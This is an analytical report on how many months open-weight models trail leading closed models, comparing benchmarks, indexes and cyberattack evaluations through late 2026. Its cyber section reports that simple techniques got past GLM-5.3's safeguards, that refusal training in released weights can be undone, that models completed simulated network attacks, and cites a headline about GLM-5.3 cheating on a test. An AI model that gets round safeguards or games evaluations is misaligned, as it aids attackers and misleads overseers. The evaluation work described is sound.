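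That December, CAISI published its results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model at its release in November. They show that an overall lag was hard to state because it depends on how much each kind of work counts. Anthropic's Opus 4, from May 2025, solved 67 percent of the software problems, and Kimi solved 56 percent. On the competition mathematics problems in OTIS-AIME 2025, Opus 4 solved 67 percent and Kimi 84 percent. So Kimi was more than five months behind on software and less than five months behind on mathematics.

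The July 2026 assessment covered Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, in December 2025.

CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months to six in two months, but this is weak evidence that the lag itself shrank, because CAISI changed the test suite in between. The July report has four domains instead of five. It leaves out ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro had trailed badly, and adds ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on software.

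GLM-5.2 beat V4 Pro by an average of only 0.6 percentage points across the seven non-cyber tests that both Chinese models took, and it scored lower on two of them. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with an American model four months newer than the one it matched with V4 Pro. GLM-5.2's better cyber skills may explain part of that difference, and the new mix of tests probably does too. An overall July score for V4 Pro would have settled the matter, but CAISI didn't publish one.

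CAISI's later tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 don't give a new estimate of the overall lag, because both covered only cyber capabilities. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported their joint tests of Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a separate study for Anthropic, describes CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3.

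Epoch's score puts Kimi K3's general ability four to five months behind. In a less formal estimate, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*) guessed six months, with four as the minimum.

### Where the extra months come from

Epoch's scores make it possible to change one choice at a time and watch four months turn into eight.

| What the estimate measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Epoch's average for January to May 2026, near misses count as ties | 4 |
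| The same average, follower must score higher | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 on its release day, Epoch's scores, follower must score higher | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro at its release, Epoch's scores, follower must score higher | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's scores | about 8 |

The matching rule accounts for two months, but it would matter much less on CAISI's scale. Suppose V4 Pro and an older American model each had a margin of error of 28 points, and their errors were independent. Under Epoch's 5 percent rule, V4 Pro could then score about 33 points lower and still count as level. At 54 points a month, that gap equals a little over half a month.

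CAISI's narrower margins of error don't necessarily make its lag estimate more accurate than Epoch's. They probably account only for luck on the tasks in its suite, while Epoch's resampling also captures some of the uncertainty about which tests to use.

Measuring one model instead of an average doesn't by itself lengthen the lag, because the lag is shortest on the day the follower releases its model. Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind on its release day, compared with an average of six months.

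The lag depends on which model is tested. On Epoch's September scores, V4 Pro has 149.24 points and Kimi K2.6 has 151.00. This difference of less than two points makes V4 Pro's lag about three months longer, because GPT-5's score of 150 lies between them. V4 Pro's lag is therefore counted from GPT-5, and Kimi K2.6's from the later Gemini 3 Pro.

CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but a better one may have existed. CAISI's May results table has no score for Kimi K2.6. If Epoch is right to rank Kimi K2.6 above V4 Pro, eight months is a fair estimate of V4 Pro's lag but too long for the best Chinese model in late April.

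The remaining candidates are CAISI's choice of tests and the weights it gives them. Both clearly widen the *score gap*. A plain average of the domain scores is a rough stand-in for CAISI's weighting, and it shows where the American lead comes from:

| Domain | Tests V4 Pro took | GPT-5.5's lead in percentage points | Opus 4.6's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 | 39 | 14 |
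| Abstract reasoning | 1 | 33 | 17 |
| Software engineering | 2 | 20.5 | 10.5 |
| Natural sciences | 2 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 2 | −2.7 |
| Average, each domain counting equally | | 20.0 | 7.7 |
| Average, each test counting equally | | 14.4 | 4.8 |

Weighting the domains equally raises GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro from 14 points to 20, because the two domains where V4 Pro did worst have only one test each. The score for one of those domains, cyber, is partly an estimate, since V4 Pro attempted only some of the tasks and CAISI used its statistical model to fill in the rest.

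Held-out tests have a similar effect. CAISI counts two of the nine tests as held out: ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench, CAISI's own test of translating software from one programming language to another. If those two are removed and the four remaining domains are weighted equally, GPT-5.5's lead falls from 20 points to 13 and Opus 4.6's falls from 8 to 4.

None of this converts directly into months, because the lag depends on which older American model had the same overall score as V4 Pro, and changing the weights or tests would change GPT-5's score too. Although cyber had been V4 Pro's weakest domain, more weight on cyber would probably have shortened the lag for GLM-5.2. In July, CAISI matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills with Opus 4.6, which was only four months older, while the model that matched it overall was six months older.

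The agreement on V4 Pro is better evidence, because Epoch used different tests, most of them public, and a different statistical model, and still placed V4 Pro next to GPT-5. So for this one model, CAISI's weighting and withheld tests seem to have added little to the lag, though they added a good deal to the score gap. They might add more to the lag of a model that developers had tuned harder to public tests.

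### Can an American agency referee this contest?

CAISI has an obvious interest in the result. NIST describes it as a key element in its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". CAISI evaluates Chinese models under an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan, and it is also assigned to assess the capabilities of "adversary AI systems". When the first DeepSeek report appeared, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. Readers would be skeptical of a private laboratory that published test results about its competitors in that tone.

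The May report drew a more specific objection. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, noticed that two of the tests with the widest gaps, PortBench and the cyber test CTF-Archive-Diamond, were CAISI's own. The commenter took this to mean that DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro for public benchmarks, but added that a less charitable reader could say American models do best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run".

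That second reading fits only one of the nine tests, PortBench, which is both CAISI's own and closed to outsiders. CAISI also built CTF-Archive, but its July report lists that benchmark as public, and the 285 challenges come from a platform that Arizona State University developed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which is not part of the government, controls ARC-AGI-2. Without PortBench, the software domain would rest on SWE-Bench Verified alone, and GPT-5.5's average lead would shrink from 20.0 points to 17.3, so PortBench can't be the main source of the gap.

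Outsiders still can't inspect PortBench for mistakes or for tasks that happen to suit American models. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description later, but the July report has only a paragraph on it.

CAISI's main defense is that it fixed the benchmark suite beforehand. This prevents the crudest kind of bias, in which a tester tries many benchmarks and publishes only the unflattering results. But CAISI could still have made a slanted choice at the start, and the suite did change between May and July. Those changes didn't consistently favor or hurt Chinese models, since CAISI dropped one test on which they did badly and added another on which they also did badly.

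Running a model poorly can also lower its scores, and CAISI took some care to avoid this. It ran V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond. For GLM-5.2, it used a mathematics prompt from Z.ai, because scores on the mathematics tests were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

CAISI's findings do not always favor the United States. In September 2025, it reported that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026, however, it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks.

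It isn't clear which answer the government would prefer, because a long lag supports the claim that American AI dominates, while a short one supports calls for action against Chinese models. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party used CAISI's work to support such calls. They cited NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, and argued that a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds in critical areas of national security".

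The best check on CAISI's findings is whether others get the same answer with their own tests. Epoch does for V4 Pro's general ability. On cyber, AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but closer to the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. AISI placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, which is slightly ahead of where CAISI placed its general ability. AISI is a less independent check than Epoch because it is CAISI's partner and works for an allied government. Nobody outside CAISI has published a rerun of its full suite with its weights, and nobody can while PortBench is closed.

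## How does the choice of benchmark change the lag?

CAISI and Epoch AI both estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind the American frontier. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it was only 2.2 months behind at release. All three comparisons use the same model, so the gap of about six months between the estimates comes from the tests and from how each index combines them.

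### Tests that no longer separate the models

Some tests are too easy to measure the current lag. On the school-competition mathematics problems in CAISI's May 2026 evaluation, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. GPT-5.5 couldn't have scored any higher, so the three-point gap could mean a lag of a few weeks or a year.

On the IRT curve, raising the chance of solving a question from 97 to 99.9 percent takes about as much extra ability as raising it from 15 to 85 percent.

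A saturated test can still show when models reached past milestones, such as when open models first solved 90 percent of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The software-industry analyst firm RedMonk (2026) kept such tests in its comparison as a record of how open models caught up. But these tests can't measure any improvement in the leading models since they reached the top scores.

Leaving saturated tests in an average therefore shrinks the measured gap. Suppose an open model trails a closed one by ten points on each of ten tests. If both models reach the maximum score on five of them, the average gap falls to five points, even if the open model has gained no ground on the other five.

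Index makers respond by replacing tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models for developers and business buyers, dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench in January 2026, as VentureBeat reported, and removed GPQA Diamond that September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Harder replacements let the leading models pull ahead again, so the measured gap can also widen as soon as the tests change.

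### One model, several lags

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. If a follower trails by 20 percentage points on a test with 15 percent of the weight, that test adds three points to the overall gap.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that the best open models were about 2 to 3.5 months behind on this index in June 2026. It put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, and V4 Pro level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February. By this method, V4 Pro outscored every earlier closed model in the data, including GPT-5, which CAISI considered equal to V4 Pro.

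The weights help explain the disagreement. Artificial Analysis shifted the index toward agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, a day before the page's data was collected. According to scaling01, these tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the weight by July. CAISI gave 40 percent of its weight to cyber skills and abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro did worst.

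Kimi K3 shows a similar spread:

| Measure of Kimi K3 | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest closed models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, on the day its weights came out | 3.1 |
| ECI, nearest closed models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |

The shortest lag reflects what Kimi K3 is good at. Artificial Analysis ranked it first on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office-software workflows, with 53 percent. But it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, which counts toward the ECI but not the Intelligence Index. scaling01 treats the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general capability. That seems fair, so a business choosing an office assistant and a government tracking scientific ability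 could reasonably use different lags.

Developers can choose even more favorable sets of tests. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, including 24 on vision or agentic tasks and none on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Those counts depend as much on which tests Moonshot selected as on the model.

### Twelve points instead of three

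On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in its index, and the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12, even though the models hadn't changed. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open model, scored 55 on the old version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and 46 on the new one.

The published scores and weights show where most of the new gap comes from. The table compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Opus 5.5, the leader on the new version:

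| Test | Weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 34% | 59% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 37% | 68% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | at most 28% | 46% | at least 2.7 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | 10% | 45% | 61% | 1.6 |
| The other five tests together | 50% | – | – | about 1 or less |

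The four tests at the top of the table carry half the weight and account for about eleven of the twelve points. All four were new or revised in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, so an index built on that test alone would have shown no lag.

Besides changing the subject matter, Artificial Analysis raised the share of tests with private questions or answers to 60 percent, which may have separately hurt open models. It also counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open before Moonshot had released the weights. The best model that people could already download scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and 4 behind Anthropic's much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

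These gaps can't be converted into lags unless the same tests also cover older closed models. Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index for this purpose on the same day. *AI Trends* describes the index as an IRT estimate across the company's tests, so it can keep one scale while the tests change.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) used that scale to calculate the most recent lags, for 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, eight days after the main index had shown its gap quadrupling.

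Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. For anyone who can't use Chinese models, the lag in December was therefore about six months instead of three.

### Why an index can show less lag than its tests

An index lets a follower's strengths offset its weaknesses. If a follower leads on one test and is ten months behind on another, its average lag is five months, counting the lead as zero. But its combined score can match that of a leader released last week if its lead on the first test is large enough in points.

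In a mid-2026 post, *Prediction*, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, found this pattern by measuring how much earlier closed models had reached the best open scores. On the Intelligence Index, the lag was shrinking toward zero, and the post's title predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, however, the lag stayed flat at just under five months. On the predicted day, Raschka still found a lag of three months.

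An average over separate tests exposes weaknesses that a composite can hide, but it isn't necessarily the better figure. It counts a narrow test as heavily as a broad one and includes tests that may no longer matter.

### Today's tests on yesterday's models

In the June series on the Intelligence Index, the lag peaks at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, released that March. It later falls to about three months. The early figures are less reliable than they look because they come from applying the index's 2026 tests to models from 2023 and 2024.

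Under the IRT formula, a model four units of ability below a question's difficulty has a 1.8 percent chance of solving it, and a model five units below has a 0.7 percent chance. On 100 such questions, that one-unit gap amounts to about one correct answer, so luck can easily reverse the two models' ranking.

In one clear case, the index ranked Solar Mini, a small open model from early 2024, above Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 2 70B and Qwen-72B, all stronger open models of the time. The page's author removed it from the series by hand. Less obvious mistakes could remain, and one misplaced score for a closed model can move the start of a lag by months.

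DeepSeek V3 did better on tests from its own time. SemiAnalysis gave it 94.1 points and GPT-4o 95.5, and considered them matched. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so V3's lag on those tests was about 7.5 months instead of 9.8. Either way, the lag peaked only briefly. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3, and Raschka puts R1 130 days behind on the Progress Index.

Even modern scales that each use a single set of rules can disagree about old models. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B's lag at release at 71 days, because GPT-4o ranks at or above it on the Progress Index. On the ECI, Llama 3.1 405B ranks just above GPT-4o, and this small difference in ranking reduces the lag to 33 days.

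Methods that divide a score gap by a rate of progress have another weakness, since they depend on the distances between models as well as their order. Changing the benchmarks can alter the results calculated from those distances even when the order stays nearly the same. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a capability scale to track AI prices at constant quality. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the order of the models, with an agreement of 0.998 out of 1. But it shifted the estimated rate of price change by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a main estimate of a 0.73-point annual fall.

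### A new set of tests for each period

SemiAnalysis tried to avoid both saturation and impossibly hard tests in its August 2026 study by using different benchmarks for different years. It divided the history of language models into three periods and compared models within each:

| Period | Examples of tests | First closed model | Open model that caught up | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022 to 2024 | GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 |
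| Reasoning, 2024 to 2025 | AIME, Humanity's Last Exam | o1 (preview version) | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 |
| Agents, since 2025 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE, BrowseComp-Plus | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
| Agents, since 2025 | the same | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |

The firm ran most of the tests itself. It rescaled the scores on each test so that the best result of each period equaled 100, then averaged the tests with equal weight. Hard tests still have more influence on the average, because rescaling widens the gaps more when the top score is low. If the leader scores 40 percent and the follower 20, the rescaled gap is 50 points, compared with about five if they score 95 and 90.

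SemiAnalysis concluded from these results that open models take half as long to catch up in each new period. The lags of 17, 8.5 and 4.8 months fit that claim well, but the first and last depend on the starting point. The 17 months in the table run from March 2023, when OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 would make the first lag about 20 months. If GPT-5.2 is the model to catch in the agent period, the last lag is 6 months, which is only about 30 percent shorter than 8.5.

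SemiAnalysis started the agent period with Opus 4.5 because experts found it reliable, although GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and scored higher on the firm's own tests. With only three periods to compare, a single choice like this can determine whether the time halves.

The measured lag also depends on which open models the firm selected, a choice it acknowledges was subjective. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86, more than ten points above the 75.7 needed to match GPT-3.5 Turbo. An open model outside the selection could have passed 75.7 earlier, which would shorten the first wait and weaken the trend.

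The study also measures only how long open models took to match the first closed model of each period. It leaves out the stronger closed models that followed, such as o3, which no open model matched on the ECI for 9.4 months. Closed developers also began releasing models more often. SemiAnalysis counts an average of 213 days between their releases in the first period, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Catching up therefore took 2.4 release cycles in the first period, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 to 3.7 in the third. Open models are matching each period's first closed model in fewer months, but closed developers release at least as many newer models in that time as they did before.

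SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells research on the AI industry, its article twice promotes a paid financial model of OpenAI and Anthropic, and only subscribers can read its forecast. A simple, striking trend helps sell such products. But the firm doesn't obviously favor open models, and it reports evidence against its own scores. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the firm's tests, yet its staff still prefer Fable for daily work.

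The individual waits of 4.8 to 8.5 months are useful evidence, but the halving describes three chosen episodes and is too weak to support a forecast.

### Small gaps in human preference

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site has no fixed answers to grade against, so it turns the votes into ratings, on the same kind of scale as CAISI's.

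By this measure, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. That percentage has little meaning, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6 percent without changing any votes. At ratings near 1,500, the lead is about 40 points, enough for the American model to win about 56 percent of the votes.

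The lag implied by a 40-point gap depends on how fast the top rating rises. The gap equals six months of progress if the top rating rises 80 points a year, but three months if it rises 160. A gap of 2.7 percent can therefore mean a lag of many months.

Votes may also understate differences in difficult work, because many requests are easy enough for both models and voters can't always tell which of two confident answers is right. The investor Tunguz (2026) compared Arena ratings since 2023 and described open and closed models as about level for nearly a year after DeepSeek-R1's release. For most of that year, no open model had matched o3 on the ECI. Tunguz sees the closed models pulling ahead again in 2026.

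### Furniture and long tasks

Lags can be longer in skills that common benchmarks barely cover. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labeled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI models the manual, and asked in which step each part first appeared. Epoch AI then built a test of this skill. On the September 2026 version, which used 60 photos from three builds, the top score had risen from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. Open-weight models were about seven months behind, compared with the four months Epoch AI reported on the ECI.

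At that pace, about five points a month, a seven-month lag equals a gap of about 36 percentage points. However, the test is small, and if each photo counts as one question, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of 6.5 points, more than a month of progress. The result is good evidence that open models trail by more in visual reasoning than in general ability, but not that the difference is exactly three months.

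METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do software tasks at which the model has a 50% success rate. In preliminary tests of six DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models performed like frontier models from late 2024. That implies a lag of five to nine months.

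More recent figures are harder to find. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, louismegatron, noted that the newer version of METR's data had no Chinese models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November that measurement is also getting harder for the most capable models.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data in September and found a lag of 4.4 months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, says in the report that open models have caught up on capability, but its own trends show them still behind. The gap is narrowing, because the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months.

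Mozilla estimates that closed models' time horizon is 1.74 times that of open models. Closed models take 4.4 months to grow by that factor, which is the backward-looking lag. Open models would take 3.1 months at their own faster rate, which is the forward-looking lag. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. If open models instead doubled every 5.5 months, as closed models do, they would not catch up, because the ratio would stay at 1.74 and the lag at 4.4 months.

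## How long is the lag in cyberattack skills?

Whether open models trail by four months or seven matters much more for cyberattack skills than for harmless skills such as reading manuals. A developer can monitor the users of a closed model and block harmful requests, but nobody can recall published weights, and users can undo the training that makes a model refuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, therefore treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar skills without the safeguards.

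Anthropic deliberately used this window in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in that contrast because it sells closed models, but others have also shown that GLM-5.3 can carry out attacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that the model could attack recent versions of Firefox by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

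The lag is only a rough guide to how much time defenders have. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag from the time an attacker needs to obtain a good enough model by any route, and from the time until someone carries out an attack or installs a repair. Attackers with illicit access to a closed model don't have to wait for an open one, and those who lack the hardware or skill to run an open model have to wait longer.

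### AISI's two kinds of test

AISI uses 70 narrow tasks to test individual skills. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight require an expert with over ten years in the field. Each model gets five attempts per task, each with up to 2.5 million tokens, and its score is its average success rate. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

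GLM-5.2 kept up with those two models at all four difficulty levels, so easy tasks alone can't explain its score. The evidence is most limited at the hardest level, which has only eight tasks, so each one is worth 12.5 percentage points. AISI also tested the models on a larger set of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens per task, and the open models still matched the same closed ones.

The other kind of test, called "The Last Ones", is a long attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and its score is the average number of steps it completes. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro completed fewer steps than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier, so V4 Pro's lag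 was at least seven months.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence, partly because it has only a few simulated networks. The steps form a chain, so a model that can't get past step 12 scores 11, even if it could have done every later step. On the narrow tasks, failing one doesn't affect the score on the others. AISI also can't tell why a model stalls on a network. The model may lack the hacking skill for that step, or it may be generally bad at sustaining a plan over a long task.

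AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Those evaluations were internal, and AISI has published only the range, so outsiders can't check which models or tests produced it. AISI says its 2026 setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because AISI didn't tune prompts or tools to maximize their performance.

Comparing models at equal token limits also ignores differences in price. At advertised rates, one full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs of V4 Pro for the price of one run of Opus. Extra runs would help if the model fails by chance, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

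### Kimi K3 on the same network

In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models finished six and seven times.

One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the average number of steps is the better guide. The successful run raised that average, though, and the other nine averaged about 15 steps. Still, the one complete run shows that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone has given it a way in. The simulation has no active defenders and does not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

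The chain of steps also exaggerates the gap between models' scores, but it doesn't lengthen the lag. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model with a 98.5 percent chance per step would finish all 32 about six times in ten, and a model with a 93 percent chance would finish about once in ten.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21 percent for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points means little. Kimi K3 didn't reach the highest level of control on any of the 41 flaws, while the best models reached it on an average of 20.

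Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone. The other models' scores come from more tasks and more kinds of cyber work, so Kimi K3's has a wider margin of error. That margin doesn't account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at the one skill ExploitBench tests, which would make its overall score too high or too low.

The joint assessment didn't convert its results into a lag in months, but CAISI's earlier tests allow a rough estimate. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had matched with Opus 4.6 from February. It did worse than GPT-5.5 from April, which had scored 41 percent on ExploitBench. That puts Kimi K3 roughly three to five months behind the leading closed models when Moonshot released it in July.

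The practical gap may be smaller for someone with harmful aims, because the institutes tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards off, and ordinary customers get them with it on. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after American models declined to help.

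### GLM-5.3 and the claim to match Mythos 5

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, two weeks before the planned release of its weights. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that, by Z.ai's own account, the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, just above the 83.8 percent of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, so GLM-5.3 took about two months to catch up on this benchmark.

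CyberGym is too imprecise to separate scores 0.7 points apart. Models must reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions, so that difference amounts to about 11 flaws. If each flaw counts as an independent trial, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, nearly twice the difference. Epoch AI also judged the benchmark essentially saturated in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). About 5 percent of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and other problems with the test probably lower the highest achievable score further.

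On ExploitBench, where the best models are further from a perfect score, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent in Z.ai's own comparison, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI had measured 57 percent for Mythos Preview and 41 percent for GPT-5.5, though results from different testers are only loosely comparable. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that Anthropic also found the two models close in exploit tests. Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

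*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) estimated a longer lag using Epoch's Cyber ECI. This is a version of the ECI for cyber skills, and Epoch AI added 34 cyber tests to it because the general index contains almost none. GLM-5.3 scored 160 points, which put it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). The leaders by then, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were at 171. A model needs results on only two cyber benchmarks to get a score, and Epoch AI advises caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

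Epoch counted its six to seven months back from October, when it published its result. Mythos Preview, the first closed model in this comparison to score above 160, was announced on 7 April, 6.3 months before Epoch published. But GLM-5.3 was announced two months before Epoch published, only 4.2 months after Mythos Preview. AISI counts back from the day the open model came out, so its four to seven months should be compared with 4.2 months.

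A test by the security company Irregular is consistent with this but less precise. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of the test's 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. Closed models began the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

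GLM-5.3 solved three of the 13 scenarios, so its success rate per attempt was at most 23 percent. Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 29.2 percent per attempt on the same benchmark, so GLM-5.3 did worse if the scenarios were the same. On this test, GLM-5.3 was therefore between four and eight months behind.

### Lyptus Research and the size of the token budget

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's time-horizon method to cyber skills. It used seven existing benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped estimate how long the tasks take a person. In its 2026 study, Lyptus estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, trailed the leading closed models by 5.7 months, according to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*.

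The firm also found that the leaders' time horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A lag of one doubling time means that GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the leaders could. AISI found faster progress before Mythos Preview, with a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months no matter which single model it left out. At that pace, the same gap would be a lag of only four to five months. Estimates of the cyber lag may therefore differ partly because estimates of how fast the leaders improved differ.

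The token budget had an even larger effect on the time horizon. The Decoder reported that the horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress, more than any of the 2026 lags. A comparison is therefore meaningless if the leader and the follower get different budgets.

Even when both models get the same token budget, the measured lag can depend on the size of that budget if one model makes better use of extra tokens. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If AISI had ended the runs at that point, the two models would have looked equal, and the lag would have been four months. With the full 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 only matched the older Opus 4.5, which made the lag almost seven months.

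### The jump of April 2026

Counted to the day the open model came out, the results are closer together than the headlines suggest:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models at a similar level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | below Sonnet 4.5 | at least 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
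| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 |
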